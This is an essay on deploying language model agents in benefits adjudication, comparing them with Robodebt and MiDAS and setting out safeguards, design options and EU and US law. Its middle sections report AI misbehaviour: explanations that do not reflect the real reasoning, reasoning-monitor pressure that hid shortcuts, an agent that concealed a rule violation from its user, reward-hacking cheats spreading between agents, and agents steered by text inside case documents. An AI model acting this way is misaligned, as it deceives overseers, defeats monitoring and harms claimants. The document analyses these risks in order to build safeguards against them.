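A language model agent works from the claimant's own words, whereas a rules engine receives only a code for "left because of unsafe conditions". Rewording the same account can therefore change the model's most likely answer. Many systems also pick among likely words partly at random, so even an identical file can produce different results.

Suppose two warehouse workers quit because their manager ignored a forklift's faulty brakes. One writes in his benefits claim that he resigned over a safety violation. The other writes that he couldn't take it there any more, and mentions the brakes three paragraphs later. An agent might recommend approving the first claim and refusing the second. This kind of error would most benefit people who know the official vocabulary, who are probably not the people who most need help.

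There is little evidence from benefits work. ProADA, the agent tested on New York benefits, approved very different shares of the same eligible cases on different runs, though the simulated claimants may have caused some of the variation. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, list sensitivity to phrasing among the risks that a simple test can miss. They examined 1,304 papers on tests of agents and found no test that met all their criteria, which include realistic public-sector tasks and measures of cost and fairness.

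Language model agents can treat similar claimants differently. Robodebt gave two people with the same records the same result, although the result was wrong for both. Human adjudicators are also inconsistent, so an agent could still be an improvement on them.

### Reasons that do not explain the result

When a language model explains a decision, nothing guarantees that the explanation describes how the model reached it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) tested this by asking models opposite questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models gave the same answer to both and argued plausibly for it each time. The measured rate of such after-the-fact justification was 13% for GPT-4o-mini, 2.17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with thinking switched on.

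The trend is encouraging, but these models are now old, and the test detects only reasons that conflict with each other. It would miss a misleading reason that a model gave every time.

Developers can accidentally make the problem worse. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept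 mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. Those visible in the reasoning fell from about 89 to 80, while those that were not visible rose from about 11 to 46. Somebody who monitored only the reasoning would have thought that the model was improving.

An agency could easily make a similar mistake in benefits work, which Google did not test. After the Dutch scandal, for example, an agency might penalise an agent in training whenever its reasoning mentioned nationality. The agent might then stop mentioning nationality but still treat foreign parents with more suspicion.

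An agent can also mislead people about the steps it took. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes a currency conversion agent that had instructions to leave all arithmetic to a separate tool, and to stop and alert the user if any tool seemed faulty. When a tool gave an unexpected response, the agent broke an explicit rule and concealed this from the user. According to its written reasoning, it knew it was breaking the rule. A benefits agent that relies on a rules engine for its calculations would work under similar instructions. The currency example is a single demonstration with an older model, so it doesn't show how often agents do this.

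In that case, the agent's reasoning showed what it was doing. *Why do models task game* finds that models often misrepresent their work when their reasoning contains no plan to deceive, so reading the reasoning would not help to detect those misrepresentations.

Robodebt's letters explained very little, and MiDAS's notices gave no evidence of intent. But officials could have read the code and found the division by 26 or the rule about unanswered letters. A false explanation may be worse for the claimant than a missing one, because the claimant could spend an appeal disproving the stated reason without addressing the real cause.

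### Documents that steer the agent

An agent receives both its instructions and the case documents as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. A sentence in a document can therefore influence what the agent does next, whether or not the writer intended it to. A rules engine that reads only coded fields doesn't have this weakness.

Google DeepMind researchers measured a related effect on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks. When they added plausible but wrong advice, Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate fell from 67.4% to 36.0%, as reported in EconoTimes' *Misleading Advice Drives 46.7% Relative Decline in Gemini 3.1 Pro Test Score* (2026). A warning to watch for bad suggestions recovered only part of the loss. The advice came from the user, whom an agent is supposed to help, so a misleading sentence in a submitted document may have a smaller effect.

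The most likely case in benefits work may be an ordinary dispute with no trickery. An employer's letter states in confident legal language that a former worker "is therefore disqualified", and the worker replies in two hesitant sentences. An agent that treats the letter as guidance on the law, rather than as one side's argument, will lean towards wrongly denying the claim. Dishonest claimants could exploit the same weakness to get money they are not owed.

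### Updates and shared models

An agency that rents a model from a supplier doesn't fully control it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) set out Google's approach to that model's safety on 13 October. Five weeks later, Willison (2026), a software developer who compares new models, had dropped Argon from a comparison of the Gemini 4 range, which by then included Carbon, Neon and Hydrogen.

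A newer model can be worse at a particular job, as GPT-6 Sol's lower score on SNAP questions showed. If an agency's supplier replaces the model on 1 April, a claimant could be refused in April after a neighbour with the same facts was paid in March, even though the law and the agency's instructions had not changed. If the supplier has withdrawn the old model, nobody can rerun the March case to find out why the decisions differed. Robodebt's software, by contrast, applied the same rules until a person changed them.

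Agencies may also share a model. Michigan's case reader and New Hampshire's planned claims tool both use Google's technology, although they do different jobs. If 20 agencies each had their own system, with a 5% chance of a serious fault in any year, an average of one agency a year would have a fault. If all 20 used one model with the same 5% chance of a serious fault, there would be a 95% chance each year that no agency was affected and a 5% chance that all of them were.

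The average is the same, but the bad year is far worse. The agencies also lose a warning sign, because a state with unusual refusals can no longer compare itself with a neighbour that uses different software. But whoever finds the fault first can warn all the others. Robodebt's averaging rule was confined to the department that ran it, although Michigan made the same mistake independently.

Agents that share a model can still behave differently, because each agency writes its own instructions and small differences in those instructions can have large effects.

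### Shortcuts that spread

An agency might use hundreds of copies of an agent that read one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test how such agents influence one another. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. It could submit correct code and fail, report the faulty test, or break its instructions by writing code to get past the test.

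Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Agents with no teammate's work to copy also cheated more often when the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted (30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence).

Cheating spread even when it was caught. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. Honest warnings worked much better. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after one warning and 2 after two warnings.

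Vaid did not test benefits work either, and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on the next problem in the same conversation (70% against 32%), but a fresh agent that received only written notes was barely affected (39%). Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated.

An agency might tell its agents that a case is complete once every weekly wage field contains a number. If an employer has supplied only a quarterly total, one agent might divide it by 13 to fill the fields, and other agents might read the finished file and do the same. The agency would then be using income averaging without anyone having proposed it. An investigator of Robodebt could look for the briefing, legal advice and code behind the use of averaging, but in this case there would be no decision to use it.

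### Choices that no official made

An agent that condenses a 60-page file into one page has to leave most of it out, so it must choose what to include and how to present it. Rystrøm and colleagues call these choices "discretionary micro-decisions". They give the agent power over the case, even when an official makes the final determination.

If a summary left out the Colorado claimant's offhand remark about safety at work, the adjudicator might never ask about it. A check for invented facts would not catch the omission, because every sentence in the summary could still be true.

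Rystrøm and colleagues note that reviews of MiDAS and the Dutch scandal often criticise too much focus on the decision itself and too little on the steps before and after it. An agency would repeat this mistake if it tested only whether its agent recommends the right outcome from a tidy set of facts.

Caseworkers also choose what to leave out, but an appeal lawyer can ask them why. The older software left out even more, because it ignored everything that had no field on the form. But everyone filled in the same form, so a critic could read it and see what was missing. An agent's omissions can differ from one file to the next.

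### Whether varied errors are harder to find

A random audit can show that errors exist, whether they are fixed or varied, but the distinction matters when the agency then has to find everyone else who was affected.

Investigators could detect Robodebt's income averaging by searching for runs of identical fortnightly earnings. The government could also refund everyone who had paid a debt based only on averaging, without first working out what each person had really earned.

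Suppose instead that an agent gets 2,000 of 100,000 decisions wrong, in many different ways. No search will pick out the errors, so the agency would have to review every decision to find them all. If a proper review takes 30 minutes, that is 50,000 hours of work, or about 28 people working full time for a year. An agency that bought an agent because it was short of staff would struggle to spare those people.

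Rerunning the cases is cheaper and works well for some errors. If the agent makes a particular mistake in 20% of runs, the chance that five reruns all repeat it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. Disagreement between runs would show that a decision is unstable, although some of the decisions flagged this way would be correct. But if the agent makes the mistake in 95% of runs, that chance is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Rerunning a rules engine would never reveal a wrong rule, because the engine would apply it the same way every time.

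The most difficult errors affect one group more than others but follow no written rule. For example, an agent may be somewhat worse at judging claims from people with irregular work. Suppose it refuses 150 of 1,000 such claimants, when a fair process would have refused 100. A statistician could show that the group had been treated badly, but not which 50 of the 150 people should have been paid.

| | Fixed wrong rule | Bias against a group | Random errors |
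|---|---|---|---|
| Would a random audit reveal it? | Yes, if it affects enough cases | Yes, if auditors compare groups | Yes |
| Would rerunning cases reveal it? | No | Seldom | Often |
| Can the agency search for everyone affected? | Usually | It can find the group, but not the wrong decisions | No |
| Is there one fault for a class action to challenge? | Yes | Perhaps, using statistics | Probably not in the decisions themselves |

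Lawyers face the same problem as auditors. Deanna Amato's case mattered to hundreds of thousands of people because the same method had produced their debts. If an agent invented a resignation date in one case and overlooked a medical letter in another, each successful appeal would look like an isolated mistake.

Claimants could still challenge something common to all the cases, such as the agency's failure to test the agent or letters that gave false reasons. These arguments are procedural, so winning might get each person a new decision rather than a refund. A class action over a biased agent could succeed if the agency had kept good records and a court accepted the statistics.

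Errors from fixed rules are therefore easier to trace and reverse, but agencies won't necessarily do so. Robodebt's fault was very easy to explain, and officials knew about it for years.

### Abilities that could prevent the old failures

Agents can also do useful things that the older systems did not. Robodebt sent a letter, waited, and then averaged the claimant's income. An agent could read a claimant's explanation that she worked until December and then went back to college, compare it with her payslips, and ask for any missing ones. Follow-up questions improved models' answers in the SNAP advice tests.

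An agent could have helped in both Michigan and the Netherlands without deciding anything. In Michigan, it could have passed a claimant's explanation of an honest mistake to an examiner. In the Netherlands, it could have told parents that a contract lacked a signature while they still had time to fix it.

Agents might also give staff more time for claimants. In *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026), Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute argues that transcription tools could let social workers spend considerably more time with the people in their care, provided somebody reviews the output properly. According to Social Work Today's *‘Biased outputs’ and ‘hallucinations’* (2026), many of the social workers and managers in the institute's study reported saving significant time. Moon and colleagues cite research in which homelessness caseworkers valued tools that summarise case notes, which are often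 too dense to search quickly.

A few lines of ordinary code could have detected that a person's declared earnings varied from one fortnight to the next, so an agent's ability to notice this is a weaker argument for using agents than it may seem. Because so few recipients had a steady income, the department could even have assumed that earnings were irregular unless it had evidence otherwise. It kept averaging earnings because that let the system raise debts without staff.

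An agent would help where irregular income shows up only in text, such as a note that a café closes every winter. But the agency would have to let the agent act on what it reads. If the agent's instructions require it to average income whenever an employer doesn't reply, an agent that follows them will produce the same false debts as Robodebt.

A less obedient agent might report the rule as faulty. Claude Opus 5.5 did something similar in Vaid's experiments, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. A benefits agent that did this reliably would warn managers early in every affected case, but managers might not act on the warnings. Robodebt's managers continued the scheme despite receiving many.

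## How the recommended safeguards apply to a language model agent

The problems in both Australia and Michigan began with mismatched wage records, and agencies could easily give the job of comparing such records to a language model agent. In this invented case, a café worker earns $460 a week for the first five weeks of a quarter, and then her employer cuts her hours. For the other eight weeks she earns $200 a week, claims partial unemployment benefit and reports her wages correctly.

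Her employer reports only the quarterly total of $3,900. The agent compares the records and finds that $3,900 over 13 weeks averages $300 a week, $100 more than she declared. If it treats this average as evidence, it will conclude that she hid $800 while on benefit. Even slightly misreporting income on different aid applications can cost people benefits they qualify for, according to Axios.

The table shows how well each recommended safeguard would protect her.

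| Safeguard | With a language model agent |
|---|---|
| Legal basis check | Needs to cover the agent's actual cases as well as the written plan |
| Evidence before accusation | Works unchanged, if ordinary software enforces it |
| Notice and reasons | Needs reasons that someone can check against the file |
| Human decision on adverse outcomes | Fails if the person only approves a recommendation |
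| Publication of rules | Fails for the model itself, but has useful substitutes |
| Independent audit | Needs repeating whenever the system changes |
| No recovery during a dispute | Works unchanged |
| Appeal results fed back | Needs a search for similar cases, because there may be no single rule to correct |

### The law and the evidence

Before launch, lawyers can ask the same questions about an agent as about any other scheme, such as whether the agency may use the wage data and what it must prove before claiming a debt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme also recommended legal advice on the whole exchange of data between the benefits agency and the tax office. Such advice is even more useful for an agent, because it might combine records in ways that nobody described in the plan.

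A plan describes only what the agent is supposed to do. An agent told to resolve mismatches might start averaging wages on its own, so lawyers also need to read finished cases. If it did this in 1% of cases, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one such case (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The lawyers would have to repeat this check after any change to the model or its instructions.

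The agent should then ask the café worker and her employer for weekly figures. It could do this better than Robodebt did, but agents sometimes break written instructions, so the agency should not rely on an instruction to collect evidence before opening a debt. Ordinary software could block the debt unless every disputed week had a wage figure linked to a payslip or an employer's weekly record. The agent's eight figures of $300 would fail this test.

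If a recipient doesn't reply, the agency still knows nothing new about her wages. The Robodebt royal commission recommended recording any circumstances that affect a person's ability to deal with a compliance check. An agent could find these in old case notes, such as a note that the recipient is in hospital, and pass the case to a caseworker. The agent should not be able to remove such records, because the commission wanted staff to contact the person before removing one.

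### Notice and reasons

With any type of software, the letter to the café worker should list the disputed weeks, the figures for each week and their sources, the documents that would settle the question, and a way to reach a person.

Giving reasons is harder because an agent's explanation may not describe how it reached its result. One remedy is to require the letter to include enough facts and law for a caseworker who hasn't seen the agent's conclusion to reach the same result. The claimant can then check and dispute those reasons, even though they don't reveal what happened inside the model.

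The agency can also test the agent's explanation by changing the facts. If the agent attributes its recommendation to a payslip for $460, staff can change the figure to $200 and run the case again several times. If the recommendation stays the same, the payslip was probably not the real reason. This works best before launch, on invented cases, because doing it for every letter would be slow.

### Human decisions on debts

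Requiring a person to approve every debt would be weak protection, because caseworkers in the Los Angeles experiment often followed wrong suggestions. The caseworker should open the payslips and wage report first, write down a provisional view and only then see the agent's recommendation. At 20 minutes a case, reviewing 10,000 mismatches a year would take about 3,300 hours, or roughly two full-time jobs.

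The agency can test whether caseworkers catch wrong recommendations by planting some and stopping any they miss before a letter goes out. If caseworkers catch 60 out of 100, they probably catch between 50% and 70% of mistakes of that kind. Planted mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, so the agency would still need to audit real decisions. But a low catch rate would be a clear sign that its main safeguard wasn't working.

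### Why publishing the model explains little

Publishing Robodebt's business rules would have exposed the income averaging. A language model has no equivalent rules to read. Its behaviour depends on its weights, often billions of numbers adjusted during training, and no single weight contains the agency's rule on wages.

Anyone can download the weights of the original Llama 3 model behind the Colorado tool, but nobody can tell from reading them how the model would handle a café worker with irregular hours. Finding out requires running it on cases like hers. Access to the weights is still useful because it lets outside experts run their own tests and rerun old cases.

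Several other records would tell the public and auditors more.

| Record | What it would show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and tool permissions | What the agency told the agent to do, and whether it could issue a debt | The agent may not follow its instructions |
| Test cases with correct answers | Whether it handles known problems, such as quarterly wage totals | Developers can tune a system to published tests |
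| Error rates by group | Who receives wrong decisions, and whether these are denials or overpayments | People have to recheck many cases by hand |
| Logs | Which documents it opened and what it did in a case | They contain private information |
| Version records | Which model and instructions handled a case | They are of limited use if the supplier has withdrawn the model |

The agency could publish its error rates and its instructions, apart from the exact thresholds for fraud checks. It could publish some of the test cases and keep others secret, so that a supplier could not prepare for all of them. Each claimant should receive the log of her own case, and independent auditors should be able to see all the logs.

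The test cases need to cover the whole process. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that a good public-sector test should include realistic tasks that depend on one another. A test of a wage mismatch case should start with the employer's report and end with the letter, because a mistake in reading a payslip can affect every later step.

They also point out that fairness can mean equal performance for every group or an acceptable minimum for each. An agent that makes errors in 5% of cases with steady wages and 8% of cases with irregular wages treats the two groups less equally than one with a 9% error rate for each, but it makes fewer errors for both. An agency should therefore publish each group's error rate and set a maximum, instead of reporting only the gap between groups.

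Suppliers may object to some of these safeguards. According to Axios, AI developers don't have to explain how their products work, and many treat the details as proprietary. That is a reason for the agency to require the logs, testing rights and version records in the contract. If the agency hosted the model itself, as in the Colorado trial, it could decide when to change the model and could keep the old version, but it might have to accept a less capable model.

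### Audits, disputes and appeals

An independent auditor's findings about a rules engine hold until somebody changes the code or the law. Findings about an agent are out of date once its model or instructions change, so the auditor should then repeat the test cases, including versions that state the same facts in different words.

The auditor also needs a random sample of real cases, including some that ended because the claimant stopped replying. Checking only the debts the agent proposed would miss people who gave up their benefits. The auditor should work from the original documents, not the agent's summaries.

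The ban on recovering money during a dispute is the easiest safeguard to apply to an agent. The agency can deny the agent access to the recovery system and have ordinary software block collection until the dispute is over. An agent could improve this safeguard by recognising disputes that people raise without filing a formal appeal. If the café worker replies that she was still full time when she earned the extra money, the agency should pause the case even though she never used the word "appeal". Some people who owe money would use this to delay payment, but the agency could still collect it later.

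The commission also recommended restoring a six-year limit on court action to recover benefit debts. Agents make such a limit more important, because an agency could use them to search millions of old files for mismatches at little expense, while people would still find it hard to produce a payslip from 10 years ago.

If the café worker appeals and wins, the agency should find out why the agent was wrong. If the ruling is that quarterly totals can't prove weekly wages, the agency should add that to the agent's instructions and the rules engine at once, and review all earlier cases that depended on quarterly totals. If the agent misread a payslip, the agency should look for other cases with similar documents and rerun them.

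The agency should also turn every appeal it loses into a test case. It should repeat the full set of tests after each correction, because a new instruction that prevents one mistake can cause another. It should not train the agent on appeals alone, since the few people who appeal differ from those who don't.

### A model that extracts facts for a rules engine

The agency can also limit the harm by restricting what the agent may decide. In one design, the model reads the payslips and enters the wages for each week, and a rules engine calculates whether the agency paid too much. With $200 entered for every week the café worker was on benefit, the rules engine would calculate that the worker owes nothing.

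The weak point is the step where the model reads the documents. The café worker's first payslip after her claim might show $460, because it covers her last full-time week. If the model uses the payment date instead of the dates she worked, the rules engine will calculate a debt from the wrong figure. Even if the model reads 99% of figures correctly, about 8% of files with eight figures would contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99⁸), assuming mistakes are independent.

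Showing the claimant the extracted figures before the calculation would catch some of these mistakes. But the agency also has to pay people to write and update the rules, and the design doesn't suit questions that need judgement.

### A model that can approve but not deny

Another option is to let the agent decide only in the claimant's favour. It could close the café worker's case once her payslips explained the mismatch, but it would have to send a caseworker any case it couldn't close. Most people would get a quick answer, and the agent could not refuse anyone by itself.

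This design can still lead to wrongful denials. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 mismatches are real overpayments. The agent closes 8,000 of the 9,000 harmless cases and wrongly closes 50 of the real ones. Caseworkers receive the other 1,950, of which 49% are real overpayments, compared with 10% of the original mismatches. They may come to treat a referral as a sign of guilt, although about half the people referred owe nothing. Those people also wait longer, and many of them will have irregular work or missing documents.

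If the agency mixed in some cases that the agent would have closed, and didn't mark them, a referral would give staff less reason to suspect the claimant. The agency could also use these cases to check the agent's approvals, though reviewing them would take more staff time.

A wrong approval can harm the claimant too if the agency later reclaims the money, as it usually would in SNAP. Governments could solve this by writing off overpayments that the software caused, but they would bear the cost. In SNAP, these overpayments would also raise the state's payment error rate.

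### A model that recommends and a person who decides

The third design keeps a person in charge of every result. It suits questions that need judgement and fits best with laws that require an official to decide. It takes the most staff time, because the caseworker has to read enough of the file to be able to disagree with the agent.

An agency under pressure will be tempted to reduce that time. If the caseworker has only two minutes to review a confident recommendation that the café worker hid $800, the agent could in effect make the decision and the caseworker merely sign it. Having the agent present the evidence without recommending an outcome would reduce this risk, though its choice of evidence could still mislead the caseworker.

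For wage mismatches, it is probably best for the model to extract the figures, a rules engine to calculate the result, and a person to check the original documents before the agency claims a debt. Cases with a clear innocent explanation could close automatically. A person should decide questions such as whether a resignation was justified, with help from the model.

### Staged rollout with a comparison group

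An agency can first run the agent on real cases without letting its output affect them, while caseworkers decide as usual. This exposes many mistakes safely, but it doesn't show how claimants respond to the agent's questions or how caseworkers use its output. Magesh and colleagues found that even a carefully designed test environment could not reveal everything about real use, and they suggest introducing such tools gradually.

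The next stage should assign real cases at random to the agent or the existing process, because old case files can be a misleading baseline, as they were in the Colorado trial. Comparing counties with and without the agent is easier to organise, but the counties may also differ in their staff or job markets.

The agency would need about 1,060 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrongful denials from 5% to 8%, at the usual 5% significance level. Reviewers who didn't know which process had handled a case would then decide whether the result was right. Reviewing all 2,120 cases at 30 minutes each would take 1,060 hours, which is modest for a system that may handle hundreds of thousands of claims.

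The agency should decide in advance what would make it stop the trial. It should also count people who drop out, since a process that drives eligible people away can appear faster and more accurate. The usual alternative to giving claimants different treatment at random, which some may think unfair, is to use an untested system on everyone.

A trial of this size could easily miss rare harms. If the agent caused a disastrous error in one case in 2,000, there would be a 59% chance that none of the 1,060 cases contained one. The agency therefore has to continue audits after it expands the system, and it should test any major change to the model in a smaller trial.

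### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. This covers an agent that helps reclaim unemployment benefit. For such systems, the Act requires risk management, technical documentation, logs, human oversight and suitable accuracy. Public authorities must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before using such a system.

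These duties do not apply yet. In a 2026 amendment, the European Union postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, which covers how providers manage quality.

Systems used by public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply if suppliers put them on the market before the December 2027 deadline, unless their design changes significantly first. If a supplier sells one copy before the 2027 deadline, other agencies can buy the unchanged system afterwards and still have until 2030. Replacing the language model inside an agent might count as a significant change, but the amendment doesn't specifically settle this.

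The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) would classify most versions of the wage-mismatch agent as high-risk. The draft covers tools that recommend a decision or flag applications for investigation. It also covers tools that only grant benefits, because a wrong grant can lead to a demand for repayment. The law firm Freshfields concludes that having a person involved doesn't exempt a system. Another firm, Arthur Cox, points out that the draft also covers AI agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

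Tools that supply facts, such as an applicant's age, can be exempt if a caseworker must review the information. Summaries of medical reports can also be exempt if the caseworker must review the relevant parts of the originals. The exemption for summaries is risky because a busy caseworker may read only the summary and not notice an omission. A model that extracts wages and passes them straight to a rules engine probably would not qualify, since no caseworker checks them before the decision.

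The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026) may still change. They state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, generally prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A benefits agency can still automate such a decision if a law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.

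In December 2023, the Court of Justice applied Article 22 to SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. By the same reasoning, an agent's recommendation could be an automated decision if caseworkers nearly always follow it. But the case involved a scoring company and a separate lender, so it is less certain how the ruling applies when one agency both produces the recommendation and makes the decision.

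The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objected that the proposal would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise between member states had dropped the change. The member states agreed their final negotiating position in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the existing Article 22 remains in force.

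### US federal rules

A White House memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on rights or safety. This includes decisions about access to important government services. The memorandum gave federal agencies a year to introduce minimum safeguards, including testing before use, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies must stop using systems that don't meet these requirements, though senior officials can grant waivers.

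The memorandum applies to federal agencies such as the Social Security Administration. It doesn't directly bind the states that run SNAP and unemployment insurance, so it would not protect the café worker if a state agency used the agent.

States that run SNAP must still leave eligibility decisions to merit staff and get federal approval for AI tools. The legally safest of the three designs is therefore an agent that makes recommendations while a merit employee decides. An agent that approves claims on its own is much harder to fit within the rule, even if it never refuses anyone, because an approval is also an eligibility decision.

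Ho and colleagues argue that states may have to choose between breaking these staffing rules and missing deadlines for deciding claims. They want testing to play a larger part in the law. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that the procedures the Constitution requires depend partly on the risk of wrongly depriving someone of a benefit. An agency cannot know that risk without testing its agent.

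Ho and colleagues conclude that using AI without evaluating it probably violates due process and is probably also unlawfully arbitrary. This is an argument about how courts should apply existing law, so states can't treat it as settled. The federal tax agency has evaluated its telephone help line for taxpayers, including the automated parts, so testing on this scale is feasible.
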